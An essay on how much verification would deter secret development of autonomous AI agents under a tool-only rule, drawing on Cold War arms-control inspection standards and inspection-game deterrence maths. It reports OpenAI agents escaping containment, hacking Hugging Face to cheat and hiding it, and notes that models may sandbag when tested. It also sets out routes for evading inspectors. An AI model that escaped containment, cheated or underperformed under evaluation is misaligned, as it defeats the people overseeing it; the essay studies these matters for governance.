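# How much verification is enough to deter secret AI agent development

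## Rules that allow AI tools but forbid agents, and why breaches are hard to see

An AI tool answers questions or performs bounded tasks under human direction and does not pursue open-ended goals by itself. An AI agent plans and acts over many steps toward a goal with little human direction. A number of researchers think the most dangerous AI systems will be agents, and some of them want governments to let companies keep building tools but forbid anyone to build or run a general autonomous agent. Such a law or international agreement is a tool-only rule. Whether one could work depends a good deal on whether anyone could detect a state, company or group breaking it in secret. Detection is hard because building an agent takes nearly the same materials as building a tool.

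GitHub Copilot, as launched in 2021, was a tool that suggested the next few lines of code as a programmer typed, and the programmer chose whether to accept them. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in 2025, is an agent that works from an instruction such as "find out why the payments page is slow and fix it." It reads through the files, guesses at the cause, edits the code, runs the tests, and tries again if they fail. The programmer may check only at the end. Claude Code is built mainly for software work, but a tool-only rule would target systems that can do the same across most kinds of work.

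Very little separates an AI tool from an agent. In early 2025, Copilot's chat window and Claude Code could both run on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the chat window, the model wrote an answer and stopped. In Claude Code, an ordinary program called the model repeatedly. Such a program sends the model a goal and a list of permitted actions, such as opening a file or running a command. The model writes out its next action, and the program carries it out, adds the result to the text and sends everything back. This loop repeats until the model reports that it has finished. A competent programmer can write a basic version in a day, but the loop is of little use unless the model is good at long tasks, and developers put real effort into training for that.

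The main argument for allowing tools but forbidding agents is that tools are easier to control. A person decides on each step, so a tool's bad answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, and the tool stops when people stop using it. An agent with almost any long-range goal will do better at that goal if it keeps running, acquires money and computing power, and avoids correction, and its makers may have given it a slightly different goal from the one they intended. Advocates add that tools could deliver much of what people want from AI, especially in medicine and science. The rule does little to prevent misuse, however. A chatbot that explains how to culture a pathogen is still a tool, so a government worried about that would need another law.

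### What the proposals forbid

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, made one of the fullest cases for a line of this sort in his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*. He takes "AGI" to mean autonomous general intelligence and argues that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. He regards systems with only one or two of these properties as manageable. For example, AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is very capable but neither general nor autonomous, and a self-driving car is autonomous but narrow. Aguirre proposes the strictest licensing and the heaviest legal liability for systems strong in all three. He also proposes a hard cap on computation of 10^27 operations to train a system and 10^20 operations a second to run one.

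An Nvidia H100, the data-center chip commonly used as a unit of computing power (one H100-equivalent), performs about 10^15 operations a second at its peak. At 40 percent of peak, 100,000 H100s would need nine or ten months to reach 10^27 operations. The running limit equals the peak output of about 100,000 H100s. An inspector could therefore, in principle, check the outermost limits in Aguirre's scheme by counting chips and hours. That method would not work for the part of the scheme that concerns autonomy.

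In the 2025 paper *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern deep learning, and a dozen colleagues instead proposed building what they call a Scientist AI. It would have a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities and admitting uncertainty. It would have no goals in the world and take no actions. They want it to help human scientists and to serve as a guardrail for agents, by estimating the chance that an agent's next action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. The second use presupposes that agents exist. The paper presents a research plan and argues that it is preferable, but does not propose prohibiting anything.

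The third proposal is a bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced it on September 3, 2026, and unveiled the legislation on September 23. It has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse if it has not passed when that Congress ends in early January 2027.

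The bill permanently bans superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), this means either a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The bill also pauses work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained on 10^25 or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. (Ten thousand H100s, on the same assumptions as before, reach 10^25 operations in about a month.) After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced systems.

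The third level is the closest to a rule about agents. The bill bans any system that shows a "superintelligence precursor characteristic," which Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) describes as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and a system with any one of them is banned. The first is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up, and another is getting around restrictions to hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds three more: helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions.

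Some of these traits are hard to imagine without agency. Automating AI research, for example, means choosing experiments, running them, reading the results and choosing again. But a question-answering system can help somebody design a weapon, and a chatbot can deceive a person in a single reply. Because the bill limits capability rather than agency, it would outlaw some tools. It would also allow a modest agent that books travel or files expenses, provided the agent showed none of the listed traits and stayed below the computing threshold. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, which is compatible with a tool-only rule but does not mean the bill is one.

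None of the three forbids agency as such. Aguirre comes closest, by restricting autonomy when it is combined with generality and intelligence. Bengio and colleagues would leave agency out of the design, and Sanders and Casar would ban a set of abilities that capable agents tend to have. A pure tool-only rule simplifies current proposals, but it is still worth examining because it shares a difficulty with all three. Once a rule depends on what a system does rather than on how much computation went into it, inspectors can't check compliance just by counting chips, because the count doesn't show whether the system is a tool or an agent.

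The wording of a rule can reduce this difficulty a little. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the one-page summary that Sanders and Casar released before the text, covers a system that shows the banned capabilities or "can easily be modified to exhibit" them. Similar wording for agents would cover any model that needs only a simple program to act by itself. That includes most capable language models, because the loop described above is a simple program. Compliance with such a rule would be easier to check than compliance with a ban on actual agency, which would permit the models and require catching people who use them as agents. But the broader rule would come close to banning strong models of any kind.

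### Agents in late 2026

A tool-only rule adopted now would come after agents already exist. The Senate bill's sponsors said in a press release, quoted by Reason, that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI." Reason's writer, a critic of the bill, concludes that it would outlaw what the frontier laboratories are already developing, which seems right given the sponsors' description.

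Much of this activity goes on inside the companies. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported two disclosures from leading laboratories in one week of September that AI increasingly builds the next version of itself. In November, as Reason reports, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks roughly twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI within research and development. Agents also run in large numbers. Sanders's announcement cited an incident in which, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents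 also tried to hide the cheating, though they acknowledged to one another that it went against their instructions.

Inspectors enforcing a tool-only rule would start at a disadvantage, because a violator would mostly be continuing work that used to be legal. Nuclear inspectors look for a scarce material that few people have reason to handle. In AI, thousands of engineers already know how to build agents, and existing models can already do much of what an agent does. Copies of some capable models are also on private computers, because their developers published the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

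### Three ways to break the rule

A violator could go about it in at least three ways, and they leave different traces.

One way to break such rules is to mislabel a training run. At a declared site, meaning a computing facility it has reported to inspectors, a developer reports a large run as work on a tool, such as a system for answering chemistry questions, when the run is actually teaching the model to pursue long tasks by itself. The two kinds of run look alike from outside. Both start from a base model that has learned to predict text, and both then usually go through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training program strengthens whatever led to good results. They use the same chips, and their power draw and total number of operations can also be the same. They differ in the problems used for training. A chemistry tool practices on questions with known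 answers, while an agent practices on simulated offices, web browsers and software projects where success comes only after many steps.

Even an inspector who saw the problems might hesitate to report a breach. The developer could say that it is training a coding tool, and that the model has to run and correct its own programs to learn to write good ones. This is a reasonable way to train a coding tool, but it is also good practice for an agent. Some developers would break the rule this way unintentionally, and a deliberate violator could claim to be one of them.

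The second kind of violation, an internal agent, can happen even if the training follows the rules. The developer builds a permitted tool, sells it as a tool, and then runs it in a loop on its own premises to do its own research. The software that runs the loop is ordinary, and an engineer can delete it in a second. The agent runs on the same machines that answer customers' questions, where a few thousand copies of the model working by themselves could look like heavy customer use. Outsiders can't buy the agent and test it. The Hugging Face incident may mislead here, because those agents attacked another company. An internal agent that only does research and stays on its developer's systems has no victim to raise the alarm, which leaves employees as the people in a position to know.

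The Senate bill covers internal as well as external deployment, as Reason notes, so its drafters anticipated internal use. But the safeguard Roll Call describes, final approval from the new department before public deployment, would not catch an agent that is never released publicly. Casar has more recently suggested a much narrower ban, a "skinny bill" aimed only at recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI. Breaches of that ban would also be hard to see, because recursive self-improvement is about the least visible conduct a ban could target.

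Requiring a person to confirm each action does not reliably separate tools from agents either. Programmers who use coding agents already get tired of approving each step and let the software approve its own. It can be hard to tell from a log whether a thousand approvals came from a script or a bored employee, and it isn't clear that the employee's approvals amount to human direction anyway.

The remaining route is a hidden project at a site that is never declared to inspectors. The site could be a government laboratory, a company's unreported data center, or capacity that a group rents under other names. The mixing of lawful and unlawful work matters less here, because no one is inspecting the work. The violator must instead get chips, electricity and skilled people without drawing attention. Starting from a published or stolen model helps a great deal, because the project can skip the long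 first stage of training and use its computation to turn the model into an agent and run it. This may also keep the project under a computing threshold, depending on whether the law counts the operations that someone else used to train the original model.

### The inspector's two tasks

Several people who want limits on AI already assume that enforcing them would involve inspection. When the Senate bill came out, Representative Ro Khanna called for an agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards." Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, had earlier asked for a deal between the two governments that would be "enforceable, verifiable." Neither phrase specifies what inspectors would have to establish.

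States in the nuclear nonproliferation system declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks the declarations for correctness (whether what a state has declared is true) and completeness (whether the state has declared everything). For decades, inspectors spent most of their effort on correctness. After the 1991 Gulf War, it emerged that Iraq had run a large secret weapons program alongside its declared activities. In 1997 the agency adopted a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, that gave inspectors more information and wider access so that they could look for what states had left out.

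Mislabelled training is a failure of correctness, because the site and the run are listed but described falsely. A hidden project is a failure of completeness. An internal agent can be either, depending on how the rule asks developers to report. If they must list every use of their models, leaving the agent out makes the declaration incomplete, and if they describe its workload as customer traffic, the declaration is incorrect. To check correctness, inspectors need access to a known site and some way of learning what the machines there are doing. To check completeness, they have to search everywhere else, using satellite images, chip sales records, electricity use and informants. They can never quite finish, because they would expect to find nothing whether a party was honest or had hidden its project well.

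A regime that checks declared sites well but is bad at finding hidden projects may deter less than it seems to, because deterrence depends on the chance of discovery on the route a violator would actually take. Suppose, for illustration, that inspectors would find mislabelled training nine times in ten, an internal agent five times in ten and a hidden project two times in ten. A violator who knows these odds, and who can get the same agent by any route, would choose the hidden project, and better checks at declared sites would not raise that two-in-ten risk. In practice, a hidden project is slower, costs more and does without the staff and hardware of a working laboratory, so pushing a violator toward one still has some value.

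Inspectors could not guarantee that they would catch everyone who took one of these routes. Police don't catch every thief either, and people still consider laws against theft useful. But a thief who escapes does not usually become stronger than the police, whereas someone who secretly builds an agent might. How likely and how early would detection have to be to deter people from trying?

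## The arms-control standard of adequate and effective verification

The governments that negotiated nuclear treaties during the Cold War faced the same question, and they gave up early on catching every breach. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could detect an underground explosion from far away, but scientists could not always tell a small one from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to investigate some of the doubtful tremors on site. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year. The Americans had lowered their demand to ten and then to seven, but would go no lower. *Towards a Test Ban*, a Harvard Crimson article from that March, reported their reasoning that a test below five kilotons, about a third of the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, could otherwise go unnoticed. The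 article argued that advances in seismology had already made the demand look unwarranted.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on what arms control can teach advocates of limits on AI, points out that neither number came from a seismologist. Each was a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, the two sides exchanged lists of seismic stations and measurements of background noise in ten meetings that January, but the talks still broke down. Khrushchev held that more than three inspections would amount to spying. He also believed that Arthur Dean, the American negotiator, had offered two to four. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten, in informal conversations without an interpreter. Better instruments could reduce the number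 of unexplained tremors, but President Kennedy still had to decide how many to accept.

In July, Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of three inspections. The treaty that the two countries and Britain signed in August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It left underground tests legal, and the United States began preparing for larger ones that same month. The two sides also disagreed about other things, so a compromise on inspections might not have saved the full ban. But they ended up with no ban on underground testing instead of an imperfectly inspected one. A panel of experts under James Fisk had advised the Kennedy administration to weigh the risks of a treaty against the risks of the alternatives. That comparison is easy to forget when people are arguing about how a party might cheat.

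### From "adequate" to "effective"

Nixon set out the next version of the standard in 1969 in *Letter From President Nixon*, addressed to Gerard Smith, who was about to lead the American side in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). He told Smith that any limits had to be verifiable. He conceded that this might not be possible "with 100 percent assurance" but insisted that "the margin of uncertainty must be reasonable," and said he would judge whether it was. He also wanted to know of Soviet cheating early enough to protect American security, so timing was already part of the standard.

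By the time Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT II treaty in June 1979, the usual word for sufficient verification was "adequate." The Congressional Research Service (1982) explained that specialists avoided "verifiability" because it implied a capability nobody could attain. They instead rated their confidence that verification was adequate, on a five-step scale from high to very low. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence used a similar scale in its *Principal Findings on the Capabilities of the United States* (1979). The committee had high or high-moderate confidence in monitoring most of the treaty's numerical limits, and low confidence in monitoring a few other provisions. In *Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (1979), the White House took these findings to confirm that the treaty was "adequately verifiable." However, the committee had noted that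 its ratings described the uncertainties of monitoring, not their military significance.

*SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper by Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman of Ohio State University, calls verification adequate when it "makes the chances of timely discovery high enough to deter a significant violation." In its example, a new missile goes through research, development, testing, production and deployment, and American satellites and radars had a fair to excellent chance of observing every stage except research. Even if the United States had only a 50 percent chance of detecting each of the other four stages, the Soviets would complete all four undetected about 6 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5).

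The multiplication assumes that the four chances are independent. A country that has hidden its tests may well be good at hiding its factories too, in which case more than 6 percent of such programs would go undetected. But Milburn and Watman thought the real odds of detection were much better than even, and a major weapon took at least ten years to get from research to deployment, which left a lot of time to notice it.

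Ronald Reagan's administration replaced the "adequate" verification standard with "effective" verification. *The Verification Issue* (Dewey, 1987), a paper for the conservative Heritage Foundation, called this a stricter test that emphasized on-site inspection. The administration applied it to the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987. The treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers. Inspectors could count the missiles and watch their destruction, return to listed sites at short notice, and permanently monitor the gates of one missile plant in each country.

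Paul Nitze, Reagan's senior adviser on arms control, defined effective verification in terms that later officials repeated. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) quotes his definition from the Senate's hearings on the INF Treaty. Under this definition, if the other side exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way," the United States had to be able to detect this "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit."

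Nitze had said much the same to the National Press Club on December 15, 1987. The text of his speech is in a declassified CIA file, *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* (1988), named for the deputy director's statement on monitoring the INF Treaty. The CIA has withheld the statement itself, but newspaper clippings in the file give an idea of what worried the senators. The Soviets had declared about 650 SS-20s, the most important of the banned missiles. According to one clipping, the CIA put the true number at about 700 and the Defense Intelligence Agency at 1,000 or more. If the higher estimate was right, the Soviets could destroy every SS-20 they had declared and still have several hundred left.

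Nitze did not promise that inspectors would find hidden missiles. He said that only inspections anywhere and at any time, with no right of refusal, would offer hope of a guarantee, and that the United States did not want to give Soviet inspectors such access on American soil. He argued that the Soviets could not test hidden missiles, train troops to use them or maintain bases for them without being seen, and that without these activities the missiles would not be a militarily significant force. *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented* (Belcher, 1988) reported his testimony to the Senate the following month that the Soviets could maintain a significant secret force only at great cost and risk, and that the force would become less and less reliable.

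Nitze's definition requires verification to detect any significant violation early enough for a response to deny the violator the benefit. What counts as significant determines how hard the other requirements are to meet. Nitze could admit that some missiles might stay hidden because he had an argument that they wouldn't matter.

If verification only has to detect significant violations, a violator who knows the threshold can stay just below it. James Baker, then secretary of state, repeated Nitze's definition in 1992 and added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk.

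### The dispute over significance and deterrence

Dewey thought the "adequate" standard of the 1970s rested on five false assumptions. Its supporters assumed that the mere possibility of detection would deter cheating, that cheating would be irrational because the treaties were so valuable, and that any secret gains would be too small to matter. They also assumed that the ability to monitor meant the ability to detect cheating, and that the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint American and Soviet body, would settle complaints.

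Dewey's main evidence was that the Soviets had cheated anyway, by developing a forbidden missile and building a forbidden radar at Krasnoyarsk, and had faced almost no consequences. He also pointed out that most evidence of cheating is sketchy, and that analysts don't like to declare a violation without proof, which satellites can rarely provide. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* added that even if on-site inspection worked, the Soviets would have no incentive to comply with a treaty that did not penalize violations.

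Defenders of the treaties disputed this reading. The Los Angeles Times' *To Catch a Treaty Cheater* argued in January 1988 that the commission had resolved most disputes to both sides' satisfaction until the Reagan administration wrecked it, and quoted an American general who had testified that the Soviets complied with "the large majority of the treaties." The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had found that Soviet concealment increased in the 1970s until persistent American complaints in the commission stopped the increase. But the committee had also warned, much as Heritage did, that the ability to detect violations would be of little use without the will to pursue them.

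*The Verification of the SALT II Agreement* (Aspin, 1979) claimed that American surveillance could detect any Soviet attempt to gain a significant military advantage by cheating, which doesn't require detecting every violation. Hafemeister, who had worked on arms treaties for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, applied a similar standard when he looked back at the INF Treaty. The government's list of clear Soviet violations included two missiles left at a base too long and some launchers parked temporarily outside the agreed boundaries. He attributed most of the violations to sloppiness and procedural disagreements. By comparison, the Soviets had destroyed 1,846 missiles.

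One case fits the defenders' argument less well. In early 1990, East Germany announced that it was eliminating its SS-23s, a type of missile that the treaty required the Soviets to destroy. The United States learned only from this announcement that there were 72 of them in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria. The Soviets said they had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect, but the American government concluded that they had negotiated in bad faith and had probably broken the treaty's rules on elimination. The most intrusive inspections the two countries had ever agreed to had missed these missiles, which supports Heritage's argument about detection. But 72 shorter-range missiles made little difference to the balance of forces in Europe, especially with the Warsaw Pact falling apart, which supports the defenders' argument about significance.

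People who agreed about the facts could still disagree about whether there had been a violation. In *Technology and Politics*, a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's 1985 book *Verification: How Much Is Enough?*, the physicist Allan Krass argued that photographs and seismographs can identify suspicious activities, but that deciding whether these amount to a violation is far more subjective and inseparable from the political mood of the time. Hafemeister describes an example from 1987, when six American agencies split evenly on whether the Soviets had probably exceeded a limit on the size of underground tests. Reagan broke the tie by charging a "likely" violation. His successor dropped the charge three years later, after measurements at the Soviet test site.

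Krass also blamed the wording of the treaties. SALT II let each side encrypt the radio signals from its missile tests, except when doing so "impedes verification," which the negotiators defined poorly. The Soviets encrypted more and more of their signals, and in 1984 Reagan accused them of a violation. Krass granted that vague terms spare negotiators a long argument over details and leave room for new technology. But SALT II defined its weapons in meticulous detail, while a tool-only rule would be vague about what it prohibits.

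### What could count as a significant violation by an agent

Inspectors can't count agency the way they count missiles. SALT II limited some qualities of weapons as well as their numbers, and the Senate committee found the limits on qualities far harder to monitor. Even so, a missile's qualities can be observed during a flight test across Siberia, while a developer can test an agent indoors, out of view.

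Arms negotiators often dealt with things they could not see by counting something else. SALT limited launchers because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspection. Nitze told the Press Club that in later talks the Soviets agreed to count each heavy bomber of a given type as carrying a fixed number of cruise missiles, regardless of how many it actually carried. A tool-only rule could likewise treat every model above a certain ability as an agent, much as the Senate bill's wording on easily modified systems would, but it would also forbid many tools.

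Governments that want to keep strong tools need a measure that tracks agency more closely, and they need to agree on it before any accusations arise. Daley imagines an agreement between the United States and China in which both sides settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows one. In his example, each government must declare any training run above a set number of operations and allow monitoring of it, and an undeclared run above that threshold is a violation. This rule suits inspection because data centers and their power supplies are visible and operators can log how they use their chips.

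A violator who starts from an existing model could stay well below such a limit. On the assumptions used earlier, 1,000 H100s could perform about 10^24 operations in a month, a tenth of the level at which the Senate bill's pause begins. Whether that is enough to turn a published model into a dangerous agent depends mostly on how good the model already was. The limit would also miss an internal agent, because its developer can declare the training run honestly. Lowering the limit wouldn't solve that problem, and it would also cover a lot of ordinary work.

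A threshold based on capability comes closer to what people fear. The parties could, for example, define a significant violation as building a system that can carry out AI research by itself or break into well-defended networks. Inspectors would have to test for this, and they can test only the models they know about. The results also depend heavily on the software around the model, so a developer could pass by submitting the model with poor software and hiding a better version. Some models may also do worse on purpose if they can tell that they are being tested. Even an honest test detects an ability only after it exists. And a threshold applied to each system separately would miss a large number of agents slightly below it, though together they might do more than one agent above it.

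The length of task that a system can finish by itself is closer to what "agent" means. Evaluators often measure it by the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Suppose the limit is 40 hours. A violator could divide a 2,000-hour project, about a year of work for one person, into sixty tasks of about 33 hours each, all under the limit, and have an ordinary program pass the results from one to the next. Deciding how to divide a project isn't always easy, but a capable model can help with that too. A limit on task length would also miss agents that can do harm quickly, such as one that can break into a hospital's computers in an afternoon.

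Nitze's reasoning about missiles applies best to the scale of deployment. One secret agent might matter no more than one SS-20 in a barn, but ten thousand doing research around the clock probably would matter. Large deployments also need many chips, which inspectors can look for, although the violator can disguise the work as customer traffic. A threshold based on scale would miss a small number of exceptionally capable agents, as well as a developer that trains an agent, stores it and runs almost nothing until the day it starts ten thousand copies. Missiles have to be built one by one, but a model can be copied very quickly. This nearly eliminates the production stage, one of the four at which Milburn and Watman expected to catch a secret missile program.

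No single measure seems good enough. The best definition of a significant violation probably combines capability with scale, so that a violation is significant when a system with one of a few listed abilities runs without human direction on more than a set number of chips. An undeclared training run would be a lesser breach that would help inspectors decide where to look. Baker's addition would be useful here, because a series of runs just under the reporting limit may be the only visible part of a larger project. This definition would still miss a single brilliant agent or an agent in storage, and a government that believes either could be decisive should not accept it.

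Nitze's other tests are also harder to pass. He could tolerate hidden missiles partly because they would become less reliable without flight tests. A hidden agent wouldn't decay this way, because its developer can test it every day on the machines that run it, and it may improve itself if it is good at AI research. The timing is also worse, because a missile program took ten years, while a developer that already has a strong tool might need only months or weeks to turn it into an agent.

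Nitze told the Press Club that NATO would still have about 4,000 nuclear warheads in Europe after the treaty, so it could have responded even if a few hundred missiles had been hidden. A government that had kept its promise not to build agents might have no comparable way to respond. Daley argues that some arms treaties rested partly on each side's acceptance that the two were roughly equal and could destroy each other, and that there may be no such basis for restraint if the winner of an AI race could keep its lead for good. Inspectors of a tool-only rule would therefore have to find smaller violations than Nitze needed to detect.

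## How likely detection must be to deter a violator

Nitze's definition of effective verification doesn't specify how likely detection must be, but a government can calculate the required probability from what a violator stands to gain and lose.

Suppose that a state is deciding whether to build a secret agent while its rival keeps to the rule. Let C be what the state gets if both comply, T what it gets from a breakout (a secret advance that succeeds before others can answer it), and R what it gets if inspectors catch it in time. The state likes T better than C, and C better than R. If p is the chance that inspectors catch it, cheating is worth pR + (1 − p)T on average. Complying is at least as good when

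C ≥ pR + (1 − p)T.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(T − R) ≥ T − C, and therefore

p ≥ (T − C) / (T − R).

The right-hand side is the deterrence threshold, the lowest detection probability at which a violator expects to do no better by cheating than by complying. T − C is the gain from cheating successfully, and C − R is the penalty, or how much worse off a caught violator is than if it had complied. T − R is the sum of the two, so the threshold equals gain / (gain + penalty). *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) reaches the same result for arms control treaties by setting the payoff from compliance at zero.

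The chance of detection needed to deter a violator is 50 percent if the penalty equals the gain, 10 percent if the penalty is nine times the gain, and 100 percent if there is no penalty. The last case may explain why the Soviets built the radar at Krasnoyarsk even though it was much too big to hide from satellites.

Avenhaus and Krieger (2020) point out in *Inspection Games over Time* that only the ratio of gain to penalty matters for this kind of calculation, so nobody has to express either in dollars or lives. They also warn that in many applications people can estimate these payoffs only very roughly or not at all.

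### A worked example

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, puts numbers into the formula for a pause in frontier AI development between two rival countries. A pause is broader than a tool-only rule, but the temptation to cheat is similar. Gan assumes that each country values its survival at 1 and strategic control of what follows at 4. If both comply, or if both race, each expects half the control, for a total of 1 + 2 = 3. If one breaks out successfully, it has 1 + 4 = 5 and its rival has 1. Gan multiplies these totals by the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which falls as more countries push ahead, and subtracts the cost of developing AI or of pausing.

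| Outcome for one country | Chance of no catastrophe | Value at stake | Cost | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both comply (C) | 0.9 | 3 | 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Its own breakout succeeds (T) | 0.8 | 5 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both race (R) | 0.6 | 3 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival breaks out | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The threshold probability of detection is (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0) = 0.7 / 2.2, or about 32 percent. In this example, the violator's penalty of 1.5 comes entirely from losing the agreement, not from fines or bombing. Its rival resumes development when it detects the violation, because racing is worth 1.0 to the rival and waiting only 0.6.

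Gan says that the values for survival and control are not based on evidence, and that the other national values are also illustrative. So 32 percent is not an estimate for the United States, China or anyone else, and the threshold changes a lot with the inputs. It would rise to 58 percent if a weak response left a caught violator with a payoff of 2.0 instead of 1.0, and fall to 22 percent if sanctions reduced that payoff to zero. The threshold would also rise if a breakout were more valuable.

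A violator may also keep a lead after being detected. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) sets the value of cooperation at 1 and catastrophe at 0. In its model, the first country to defect can have a better than even chance of winning the race that follows, depending on how quickly others notice. If winning is worth 2, losing is worth 0, and a race has a 20 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defecting is better than cooperating only if the defector's chance of winning when catastrophe is avoided exceeds 1 / (0.8 × 2), or about 63 percent. Inspections that were certain to find the violation would therefore fail to deter it if they found it late enough to leave the violator a 70 percent chance.

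Inspectors don't need to be exceptional to have a 32 percent chance of detecting a violation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example in which an auditor checks 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a faulty one 80 percent of the time. The chance of catching a given fault is therefore 0.4 × 0.8, or 32 percent, and it rises to about 69 percent over three annual audits. Inspectors who visited 8 of 20 data centers at random and recognized mislabelled agent training 80 percent of the time would have the same chances, although detection in the second or third year may come too late to matter.

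Those inspectors would still find nothing at an undeclared site. If they had only a two-in-ten chance of discovering a hidden project, as in the earlier illustration, they would fall short of Gan's threshold for the kind of project a violator would choose. But hiding a project also lowers the violator's payoff. If it lowered the payoff by 0.4 whether or not the project succeeded, the threshold for a hidden project would fall to 0.3 / 2.2, or 14 percent, and a two-in-ten chance would be enough.

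### Deterrence and assurance

At Gan's threshold, an attempted breakout would still succeed 68 percent of the time. That matters a great deal if the other side has misjudged the violator's payoffs, or if the violator doesn't weigh them, because the threshold may then fail to deter an attempt.

*Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), treats deterrence and demonstrating compliance as separate functions of verification. The two require different probabilities of detection. A country that would accept at most a 5 percent chance of an attempted breakout succeeding needs a 95 percent chance of detecting it, whatever the violator stands to gain or lose. Nitze's definition is closer to demonstrating compliance. A 32 percent chance of noticing a significant violation in time would not have satisfied him, even if it was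 enough to deter the Soviets.

How much the gap matters depends on who the other side might be. Weissenberger (1991), in *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner*, divides treaty partners into Compliers, who would keep the treaty whatever the risk of detection, Violators, who would break it whatever the risk, and Deterrables, whose choice depends on the risk. Suppose a government thinks its rival is a Complier with 70 percent probability, a Deterrable with 25 percent and a Violator with 5 percent, and that Gan's payoffs apply to the Deterrable. If the chance of detection is 31 percent, both the Deterrable and the Violator cheat, and the overall chance of a successful breakout is 0.30 × 0.69, or about 21 percent. At 32 percent the Deterrable complies, and the overall chance falls to 0.05 × 0.68, or 3.4 percent. Raising detection to 90 percent would lower the chance of a successful breakout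 by only another 2.9 percentage points, to 0.5 percent.

So most of the benefit comes from raising the chance of detection past the threshold, at least with these made-up odds. But a 3.4 percent risk may be unacceptable if a successful breakout means permanently losing independence, and a government that thinks Violators are common will care much more about raising the chance of detection further.

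A clean inspection is also weak evidence of compliance when inspectors are likely to miss cheating. If a government thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is cheating, and its inspectors would catch a cheat 32 percent of the time, it should lower its estimate only to 7 percent after they find nothing. With a 90 percent chance of detection, it could lower its estimate to about 1 percent.

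Doubt about whether a rival is complying can also undermine deterrence. The 32 percent detection threshold assumes that the rival complies. In Gan's model, a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating as well, and mutual racing remains an equilibrium even with monitoring. Detection a few points above the threshold makes compliance much more stable. At 32 percent, a country is only just willing to comply, so a slight suspicion could tip it into cheating. At 40 percent, it would still comply if it thought there was a 40 percent chance that the rival was cheating, assuming the rival faces the same odds of getting caught.

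### When the inspector chooses too

The calculation so far takes the chance of detection as given, but inspectors decide how often to inspect. In the basic inspection game, the inspector chooses whether to inspect, and the other party chooses whether to comply. Each inspection costs money and, in the simplest version, always exposes a violation. If the inspector always inspected, the other party would comply, so the inspector could save money by stopping. But the other party would then start violating. In the game's only equilibrium, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, both players randomize.

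For that to be stable, each player's rate must leave the other indifferent between its two choices. The inspection rate therefore depends only on the violator's payoffs. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general solution for this rate, which reduces to the deterrence threshold, (T − C) / (T − R), when being inspected does not lower a compliant party's payoff. The violation rate depends only on the inspector's payoffs. If an inspection lowers the inspector's payoff by 1 and catching a violation averts a loss of 20, the inspector is indifferent when the other party violates 5 percent of the time.

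As a result, doubling the penalty in Gan's payoffs from 1.5 to 3 lowers the inspection rate from 32 percent to 0.7 / 3.7, or 19 percent, but leaves the violation rate at 5 percent. The heavier penalty at first discourages violations, so inspectors find less and save money by inspecting less often, until violating is as attractive as it was before.

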